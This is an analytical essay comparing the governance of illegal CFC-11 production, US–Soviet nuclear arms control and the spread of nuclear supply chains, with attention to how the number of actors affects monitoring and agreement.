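Scientists first estimate the world's total CFC-11 emissions from how quickly its concentration in the atmosphere falls. Montzka and colleagues assumed that CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average. At a concentration of 230 ppt, natural destruction then removes 230/57.5 = 4 ppt a year. If the concentration falls by only 1 ppt in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 3. One ppt throughout the atmosphere is about 24,000 tonnes, so emissions are about 72,000 tonnes a year. If the true lifetime were 50 years, this estimate would rise to more than 85,000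 tonnes. Estimates for other years would rise as well, so scientists know the change in emissions better than the level.

Air mixes slowly across the equator, so a gas emitted mostly in the Northern Hemisphere is more concentrated there. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50% after 2012, which pointed to a northern source.

Other gases in the same samples narrowed the search to eastern Asia, which emits a lot of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. Air from Asia often reaches the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in autumn. Every autumn since 2009, samples there that were rich in HCFC-22 had also been rich in dichloromethane. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with these two gases only after 2012.

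Finding the province required instruments much closer to the source. The stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are near enough to eastern China to detect individual plumes of pollution, which appear as spikes above the level in clean air. For each measurement, a computer model uses weather records to trace the air's path backwards and find where it had recently been close to the ground. This shows how much a given amount of emissions from each place would have added to the reading.

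Inverse estimation then finds the emissions that best explain all the readings. Suppose there are only two provinces, which emit *A* and *B* thousand tonnes a year. On one day the wind comes mostly from the first, and the model predicts a spike of 0.3*A* + 0.1*B* ppt. On another day it predicts 0.1*A* + 0.3*B*. If the station measures spikes of 7 ppt and 5 ppt, the only solution is *A* = 20 and *B* = 10. Real estimates involve many more places, and errors in both the measurements and the winds, so scientists start with a plausible map of emissions and adjust it to fit the data. For eastern China, they compared the results of four inverse estimation systems.

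The method fails far from the source because the signal becomes more diffuse with distance, as Rigby told Eos. Gosan and Hateruma gave reliable estimates only for the eastern part of China, where about 35% of the country's people live. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that signals at stations outside Asia were consistent with declining regional emissions. But much of the world had no station close enough, and nobody found where the rest of the increase came from.

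### Why the workshops were hard to police

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) considered 22 ways of making CFC-11. TEAP (2019) thought two were most likely. One was to make it in a very small plant with minimal equipment, which could produce a low grade that was good enough for foam. The other was to make it in a large existing plant designed for HCFC-22 or a similar refrigerant.

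CFC-11 producers had a ready market. China's construction boom had increased demand for insulation, and the foam makers that EIA investigated were spread across the country, according to the news agency UPI (2018). Their legal alternative, HCFC-141b, became scarcer and more expensive after its phase-out began in 2013. TEAP saw CFC-11 offered at $2,200 a tonne. Foam makers could switch back to it using the same equipment and slightly different proportions of the other ingredients. Many bought it already mixed into a liquid called white agent. TEAP warned that sellers could mislabel such mixtures, so some users may not have known what they were buying. Inspectors would have had to test the liquid or the foam as well as check the paperwork.

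Inspection is much harder when there are many sites. Suppose an agency can carry out 100 inspections a year. If three plants make all the CFC-11, it can visit each one about every 11 days. If 3,000 workshops make it, the agency can visit each one only once in 30 years. If it chooses workshops at random each year, an owner has about a 16% chance of a visit within five years. Even if inspectors never missed anything, the fine would have to exceed 30 years of illegal profit to deter an owner who cared only about expected profit.

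The same 100 inspections would be much better at revealing a widespread problem than at ending it. If a tenth of the 3,000 workshops were cheating and the agency chose which ones to inspect at random, it would find ten cheaters on average and almost certainly at least one. It would find none of the cheating workshops if it inspected only the large plants it already knew about.

China's inspections after the scandal found very little CFC-11. VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* reports that the authorities investigated 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in samples from ten, and recovered almost 30 tonnes of it, along with 180 tonnes of raw materials. TEAP estimated that the extra emissions required producing 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, because for every tonne that escapes during foam production, three or more stay in the foam. The inspectors therefore recovered less than 0.1% of one year's estimated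 production. Users may have switched away from CFC-11 or hidden their stocks before the inspectors came, or EIA's informants may have exaggerated how common its use was.

It is also uncertain whether small workshops made most of the CFC-11. If each made 100 tonnes a year, reaching TEAP's estimate would have taken 400 to 700 of them, and TEAP thought it less likely that very small plants were solely responsible. But TEAP also considered large HCFC-22 plants an unlikely source because the authorities monitored them. If production was as high as TEAP estimated, at least one of these judgments is probably wrong. The case is good evidence that many small users are hard to police, but weaker evidence that the same is true of many small producers.

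### What China and the treaty's members did

China increased inspections and introduced new laboratory methods for detecting CFC-11 in products. EIA welcomed China's early plans, which included naming the blowing agent in sales contracts, but warned that if officials closed only a few companies, similar companies could appear in other regions.

In November 2018, the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and asked every government to enforce the phase-out and report possible breaches. The decision named no country and imposed no penalty. EIA argued that the scale of the illegal trade showed the treaty's enforcement system was inadequate.

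Another way to reach hidden workshops is to control what they need to buy. Both of TEAP's most likely methods start with carbon tetrachloride, which reacts with hydrogen fluoride:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. TEAP estimated that the illegal producers would have needed 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of it a year; the higher figure applies if they also made some CFC-12. Plants that make chloroform and dichloromethane unavoidably produce carbon tetrachloride too, and TEAP found that only China had enough spare capacity at such plants to supply large-scale CFC-11 production. Carbon tetrachloride has fewer producers than foam does, so its production is a possible chokepoint. If inspectors account for all the carbon tetrachloride these plants produce, they can cut off the supply to workshops they have never found.

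Companies legally use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, so a ban would not work as well. Officials have to track it to each buyer and check that the buyer used it up. In a later decision, the parties reminded governments to include imports and exports of such raw materials in their licensing systems, and asked TEAP to study the link between carbon tetrachloride production and the unexpected emissions.

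The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, recorded that by the end of 2019 Stephen Montzka and Sunyoung Park could present preliminary data to the parties showing that emissions had fallen globally and in eastern China. Final estimates confirmed the decline. The table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year, with uncertainties of one standard deviation.

| Area | 2008–2012 | Period of higher emissions | 2019 |
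|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | About 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The global ranges overlap mainly because CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere is uncertain, which affects the estimates for every period. The change between years is clearer, with global emissions falling by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline from 2014–2017 to 2019, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too. These declines occurred before the pandemic reduced industrial activity.

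The effect of the public exposure is harder to determine. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, both of which can escape when a plant makes CFC-11, were also higher than expected after 2013. They fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, before the first scientific report came out in May 2018. Tighter enforcement is still the most likely reason for the decline, but some of that enforcement may have begun before the rest of the world knew about the problem.

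### Broken control or a corrected breach

CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019. The case can be read as a breakdown of control once production and use spread to many small companies, or as a breach that the regime caught and corrected within a few years.

If production started earlier, the regime took longer to detect it than that timeline suggests. The Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* puts the probable start around 2007 and the total undisclosed production by 2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes, or roughly one to two years of world output at its peak in the late 1980s. On this estimate, illegal production continued for about 11 years before anyone reported it. It also added about 300,000 tonnes to the bank, which will leak for decades unless somebody destroys the foam.

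The second reading still describes the outcome more accurately. The Secretariat expects the ozone layer's recovery to be delayed only slightly if governments comply from now on. In a total-effort problem like this one, a regime can survive a breach that lasts years. If a single workshop could have caused a disaster, finding that workshop after 11 years would have been too late.

The case also had few key actors at the level of governments, since China alone had authority over all the companies in the region that scientists had identified. If those companies had been spread across 30 countries, the regime would have needed 30 governments to act, some of them with little money for inspections.

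Scientists could detect hidden CFC-11 production however many producers there were. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so enough hidden production eventually becomes detectable in the atmosphere, whereas a smuggled AI chip leaves no such trace. Scientists noticed the extra emissions without knowing about a single workshop. But they could trace them to a region only because there were monitoring stations nearby, and this part of the system is now in trouble.

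### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that China had phased out CFC-12. They also noted that atmospheric observations suitable for checking the country's CFC-12 emissions after 2020 had been lacking.

The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and data reporting and combat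 illegal trade.

Some of the largest remaining emissions come from legal production. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that the paper projects 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century, enough to delay ozone recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years. That would be a larger setback than the Secretariat expects from the illegal CFC-11.

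The November meeting also considered HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that is mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22. The emissions governments report still do not match the amounts scientists observe in the air, even though HCFC-22 is made in large chemical plants, which are much easier to find than foam workshops.

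## How having only two superpowers shaped nuclear arms control

People who argue that few actors make governance easier usually cite the two nuclear superpowers alongside CFCs. For most of the Cold War the world was bipolar, meaning two states were far stronger than any others. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all of them.

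The United States and the Soviet Union were the two nuclear superpowers from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, until it broke up in 1991. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and first agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987. The number of superpowers did not change in that time, so it cannot explain why the agreements came when they did, but it may have made them easier to reach once other conditions changed.

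### Why two rivals might find it easier to agree

Two states have one relationship to manage, while three have three and five have ten, since *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each of two rivals can aim its satellites and spies mainly at the other, and each knows whom to blame for a breach. When American aircraft detected fresh radioactive debris in 1949, the source was obviously the Soviet Union, since no other state was close to having a bomb. Two large powers with similar weapons can also bargain missile for missile, and they can ignore other states as long as those states' arsenals are small.

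The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the number of great powers changes how states protect themselves. When there are more than two, each relies on allies as well as itself, so it has to guess which states will support each other. When there are two, each relies mostly on itself and can lose an ally without much harm to its security. China broke with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and France left NATO's military command in 1966, and neither event changed the balance between the superpowers much. Waltz was mainly explaining why two powers might avoid a great war, but a state that relies on its own weapons also has a reason to build more of them.

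Two rivals can also retaliate without hurting anyone else, as Oye argued. But retaliation works only if each side can recognise a breach and change its own policy in response, and having a single rival guarantees neither. The superpowers disagreed about what would breach their 1972 understanding on détente. Weapons makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one. Oye's remedies include agreed surveillance and cutting arsenals in small steps, so neither side risks much at any one time.

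### Why two equals might find it harder

In 1991 the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states. Suppose a deal gives each signatory a gain of 3, and each cares only about how far it gets ahead of the others' average. With two states, both gain 3, so neither gets ahead or has a reason to sign. If there is a third state that doesn't sign, each signatory's rivals gain an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so each signatory gets ahead by 1.5. Real states also care about their own safety, but the more they care about getting ahead, the harder it is to bargain when there are only two of them.

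Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had similarly argued in 1964 that when there are more great powers, each has less attention for any one rival, so a quarrel between two of them is less likely to escalate. The superpowers gave each other most of their attention, which led to an arms race. The United States had more than 25,000 warheads by 1963, the year the two countries signed their first major nuclear agreement.

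### Banning the tests that everyone could detect

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear states, paused testing and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and one of the reasons it gave was that France, an American ally, had started testing. Even with only two superpowers, a third state's tests could give one of them an excuse to resume its own.

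Negotiations over a complete test ban stalled on inspections. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect seven suspicious events a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance.

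Having only three negotiators, two of them close allies, probably made this quick trade possible. France and China refused to join, and there would have been no treaty in 1963 if it had needed their consent. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty could last despite these tests because fallout is a total-effort problem, in which each country's restraint helps even if others continue, and because neither programme threatened the superpowers' lead. The treaty also made it harder for newcomers that signed to develop a bomb, so the superpowers gained relative to others, as in Snidal's argument.

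The signatories largely obeyed the treaty, and fallout dropped sharply, but the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, and nearly all of those later tests were underground.

### Freezing missiles and limiting defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) dealt with weapons that could reach the other side's homeland: long-range missiles on land, missiles on submarines, and bombers. In 1972 they produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers, at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower number because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Two governments could agree on how to weigh these different advantages against each other. A third would have had to accept the same weighting or negotiate a separate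 one with each of the other two.

The timing of limits on nuclear arsenals depended on rough parity between the superpowers. In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. A freeze would have preserved that lead, so Moscow had little reason to agree to one until it had nearly caught up.

The freeze also depended on satellites. The United States had photographed Soviet territory from orbit since 1960, and by 1972 both sides could count silos and submarines without sending inspectors. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the freeze did not limit warheads. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three each, which raised the number of warheads in those silos to 1,650 without breaking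 the agreement.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and later to one site. If either side had built a large defence, the other would have wanted more missiles to get through it. This treaty best supports the case for bipolarity, because each state's restraint directly reduced the other's need for weapons.

Third states complicated arms control even between two superpowers. In 1967 the American government justified its first planned missile defence mainly by the threat from China, but Moscow could see interceptors meant for a few Chinese missiles as the start of a larger defence. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. A small arsenal may lead one great power to abandon an agreement with another, even when the arsenal is too weak to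 upset the balance between them.

### Destroying missiles and cutting warheads

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on missiles in Europe broke down in 1983, but the same two governments reached an agreement in 1987, so the number of parties does not explain the change. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and he accepted deeper Soviet cuts and inspectors on Soviet soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the two states' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile would prove a breach. The two states destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

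The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each under its counting rules, and to 1,600 missiles and bombers each. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. START now needed five parties instead of two, and it did not take effect until December 1994. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons on their territory after negotiations that involved aid and security assurances. The five governments were able to carry out the treaty, but they did so by bringing the number of large arsenals back to two.

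According to Kristensen and colleagues, most of the fall in warheads since 1986 happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to arms control agreements. In late 1991, Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty. The end of the Cold War probably did more to shrink the arsenals than the number of parties. Having only two superpowers helped because their presidents could make and return such offers without waiting for anyone else.

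### How the superpowers left Britain and France out

Britain and France were American allies with their own nuclear weapons, so Soviet planners had reason to count those weapons with America's. In 1972 the Soviet Union declared that it could build more missile submarines if the two allies exceeded the nine they had or were building. The United States rejected this. In the early 1980s Soviet negotiators wanted to count 162 British and French missiles against the American total in Europe. Britain and France would not let others bargain over their forces, and the United States also refused to count them. Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986.

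The Soviet Union gave up little by dropping its demand to count the weapons of American allies, because their arsenals were so small compared with those of the superpowers. But when two states cut their arsenals, other states' weapons matter more. If each superpower has 30,000 warheads and the American allies have 600, the Soviet Union has 2% fewer warheads than its opponents combined. If both superpowers cut to 1,550 and the allies keep their 600, it has 28% fewer.

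Russia revived the demand in 2023, when Vladimir Putin suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, and said that any return would require taking British and French arsenals into account. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect the British stockpile to grow because the government has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260.

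### Why three large arsenals do not add up

If two states each want at least as many warheads as the other, any equal number satisfies both. Now suppose there are three states with arsenals of *x*, *y* and *z*, and each wants at least as many as its two rivals combined:

*x* ≥ *y* + *z*

*y* ≥ *x* + *z*

*z* ≥ *x* + *y*

Adding the three conditions gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2(*x* + *y* + *z*), which is possible only if all three arsenals are zero. Adding only the first two gives 0 ≥ 2*z*, so if two states each insist on matching their rivals' combined arsenals, the third must have no weapons.

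The United States and Russia could enter an arms race if each tried to match the combined stockpiles of the other and China. Russia now has about 4,400 warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620. The United States would need 5,020 to match the other two. Russia would then need 5,640, and the United States would then need 6,260. Each further round would add 1,240 warheads to the American total, even if China built no more.

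Three or more states can agree on arms limits if each accepts having fewer weapons than its rivals combined. If each of *n* states wants a fraction *f* of its rivals' combined total, equal arsenals can satisfy all of them as long as *f* is no more than 1/(*n* − 1). That is all of the rivals' total with two states, half with three and a quarter with five. Unequal limits can also work. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan had demanded equality.

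The main dispute is whether a state needs to match two rivals combined. If a state has 400 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, it can retaliate with all of them whether its enemies have 1,000 warheads or 10,000. The size of enemy arsenals matters more for missiles in silos. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 400 silos uses 800. With an arsenal of 1,550 it would have 750 left, while two attackers with 3,100 between them would have 2,300 left. A congressional commission concluded in 2023 that American forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said a few months earlier that this did not require outnumbering them combined. If the American government accepts his view, the arithmetic of matching two rivals rules out far fewer arms control agreements.

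### How large China's arsenal is

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. This figure is less certain than the American and Russian ones. China publishes no total, so the estimate combines satellite images, military parades, official statements and estimates of China's plutonium and uranium. The total exceeds 600 only because it includes up to 160 warheads assigned to new missile silos.

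The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Both projections appear to be extrapolated from the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. Even 1,500 would be less than half of the current American stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's build-up will lead to parity. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging how fast China's arsenal grows, and quotes a former American nuclear commander who said that China had outpaced every estimate. This criticism is fair for recent years, but earlier forecasts were too high. In 1984 American intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

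The gap between China's nuclear arsenal and those of the United States and Russia depends on what a treaty would count. The table uses estimates by Kristensen and colleagues for 2026.

| What is counted | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,796 | 1,670 | 34 |
| All warheads available to the military | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,420 | 5,042 | 620 |

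China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so a limit on deployed warheads like the one in New START would barely constrain it. A limit on launchers would constrain it far more, because by Kristensen and Korda's estimate China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Two countries with similar forces can more easily agree on what to count.

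The effective number of nuclear powers, calculated from the military stockpiles of all nine, is about 2.8. If China reached 1,000 warheads and the other stockpiles stayed the same, it would rise to 3.0. Concentration would barely change, but the United States and Russia would find it much harder to treat China as they once treated Britain and France.

A third power can also side with one of the other two. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes the Chinese build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports analyst Tong Zhao's view that Beijing is building up largely because it believes looking weak invites American assertiveness. If both are right, Russia has less reason than the United States to press China for limits.

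### What followed the last treaties

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The alleged breach would have been a serious problem even with only two powers, but China's missiles gave Washington another reason not to save the treaty.

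New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Before the treaty expired in February 2026, Putin offered to keep observing its main limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned this down and that his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that includes China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that the Kremlin had complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun.

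The United States and Russia could have kept a bilateral limit if both had wanted one, so the arrival of a third power alone does not explain the expiry. China had a sixth as many warheads as the United States, and keeping the limits for another year would have involved little risk from China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already led Washington to break off its regular talks with Moscow on nuclear stability.

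Larger groups have not done better. The five nuclear states recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have held informal talks since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. They met again in October 2026, but Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes a "confrontational" American presentation that same week, which repeated a charge that China had secretly tested a nuclear device in 2020. China denies the charge, which would be hard to confirm or refute from a distance because the alleged explosion was equivalent to only ten tons of TNT, over a thousand times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb.

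On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits or timetable. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts.

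Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. If those came from the military stockpile, the United States would still have 1,700, nearly three times as many as China, but Russia would have 2.6 times as many as the United States. The United States could keep rough parity with Russia only if Russia gave up 2,700 warheads in the same deal. The next day, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries.

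## How nuclear supply spread from a few states to many

Other states could build a bomb only if they could make or buy the material for it. In 1944 the United States and Britain tried to keep them from getting it by buying up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, sent geologists abroad and had his staff search tens of thousands of documents for evidence of ore in more than fifty countries. The two governments then set up the Combined Development Trust to acquire mineral rights. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) recounts that the Trust got exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and that Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their ore from the Soviet Union.

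By late 1945 the effort looked like a success. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of all countries then mining uranium. But they held only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that might be mined in ten years or more if cost did not matter. Russia and Argentina held the other 65%. Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

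Stalin did disregard them. Physics Today notes that in June 1941 the Soviets had not found a single promising uranium deposit. Ten days before Groves wrote his letter, Czechoslovakia signed a secret uranium treaty with Moscow, and most of the first Soviet ore came from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough for an industrial programme. It tested a bomb in August 1949. According to a CIA history, American analysts had predicted in 1946 that it would get one between 1950 and 1953.

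The 97% figure described existing mines at existing prices. Once governments wanted uranium badly, prospectors found it in many places. The American government's guaranteed prices set off a uranium rush in the 1950s, as Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9* describes. Hansen's *Trends in Uranium Supply* reports that prospectors made more than 20,000 finds in North America alone, and that world output peaked at 34,000 tonnes in 1959. That output was more than 300 times the 100 tons Groves had assumed a bomb project would need as a working stock.

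In September 1944, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials and that other countries could catch up within four years, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

### Why one nuclear state could not get an agreement

Agreement is not always easier when fewer actors hold a technology. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb, and it offered to give it up, but no agreement on nuclear governance followed.

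The American offer grew out of a report by consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and run every plant with a military use. States would keep control of power stations and research. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, added two demands. Violators would face penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs later. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process halfway, having given up very little.

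The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: states would first ban nuclear weapons, then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed willing to compromise over the next six months. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

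Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan talks. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that in August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and that Gromyko was certain decades later that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail.

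A monopoly may be a worse starting point for arms control than a rivalry between two equals. During the American nuclear monopoly, an agreement would have required the United States to give up a weapon nobody else had in return for promises it could not yet check. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own weapons program while it was behind and trust its rival to disarm later. The superpowers limited their missiles only once their arsenals were roughly equal.

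### How the bottlenecks loosened

Uranium ore was only one obstacle. In *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019), excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, Rosenthal and Stern call acquiring weapon-usable material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) the most important and most difficult step.

| Bottleneck | Why few states could get past it at first | What loosened it |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | There were few known mines | High prices and prospecting |
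| Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 | Plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity | Centrifuges |
| Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel | It took a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant | Reactor exports and published chemistry |
| Weapon design | Governments kept it secret | Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and much of the physics became public |

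Governments eased some of these bottlenecks on purpose. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to help countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The United States and other suppliers exported research reactors and trained foreign scientists, and at a conference in Geneva in 1955 they published much of what they knew about reprocessing. The policy also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes nuclear energy and inspects its use.

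Then more countries began to supply nuclear technology. France helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, and the Soviet Union helped China until the two fell out. In the 1970s West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, while France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. American pressure helped stop both French sales, but the United States could no longer control the spread of nuclear technology just by refusing to sell it.

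The biggest technical change was in enrichment. Early American plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each raising the share of uranium-235 slightly. The first such plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was among the largest buildings in the world. A centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed, and it needs only a few per cent of the electricity for the same output. A small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

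Centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier for states to start and harder to monitor than diffusion, which required plants expensive enough to deter most states and large enough for satellites to find. But centrifuges are still difficult to make and run. Libya bought large numbers of parts and never built a working plant, and Iran took almost twenty years to go from acquiring its first foreign designs to enriching uranium on any significant scale.

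### From seven suppliers to 48

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allowed its members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only if the IAEA could inspect how the buyer used them, but it did not list the equipment. Supplier states started meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write the list. The Zangger Committee published it in 1974. But the committee's authority came from the NPT, which France, a major supplier, had not joined.

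That same year India tested a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. In response, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975, meeting in London (Hibbs 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). Unlike a committee tied to the treaty, this informal group of seven could include France.

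Even seven governments could not agree on the strictest rule available, which was to sell only to states that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. France and West Germany resisted it. The NSG finally adopted the rule in 1992, when it had more than two dozen members, for sales to states not recognised as nuclear powers. By then inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had drawn heavily on Western suppliers, and in this case that shock did more to bring about agreement than the group's earlier small size had.

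The NSG now has 48 members, which oversee trade worth about $15 billion a year. It decides by consensus, so each new member closes a possible gap in supply but also gets a veto. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Hibbs and Dalton (2012) asked whether the group should take in every state with nuclear capabilities or only states that share its aims. India has made that choice hard to avoid because it has nuclear weapons but has never signed the NPT.

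In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China and put direct pressure on reluctant members, and the group agreed. India applied for membership in 2016. The Express Tribune reported in *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016) that 47 of the 48 members had supported India before opposition led by China blocked its admission. Hibbs writes that some accounts blame China alone, but that a significant number of members now oppose admitting either India or Pakistan, including some that back India in public. In July 2025 India's Department of Atomic Energy stated in *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025) that the application was still pending and that India would not sign the NPT to join.

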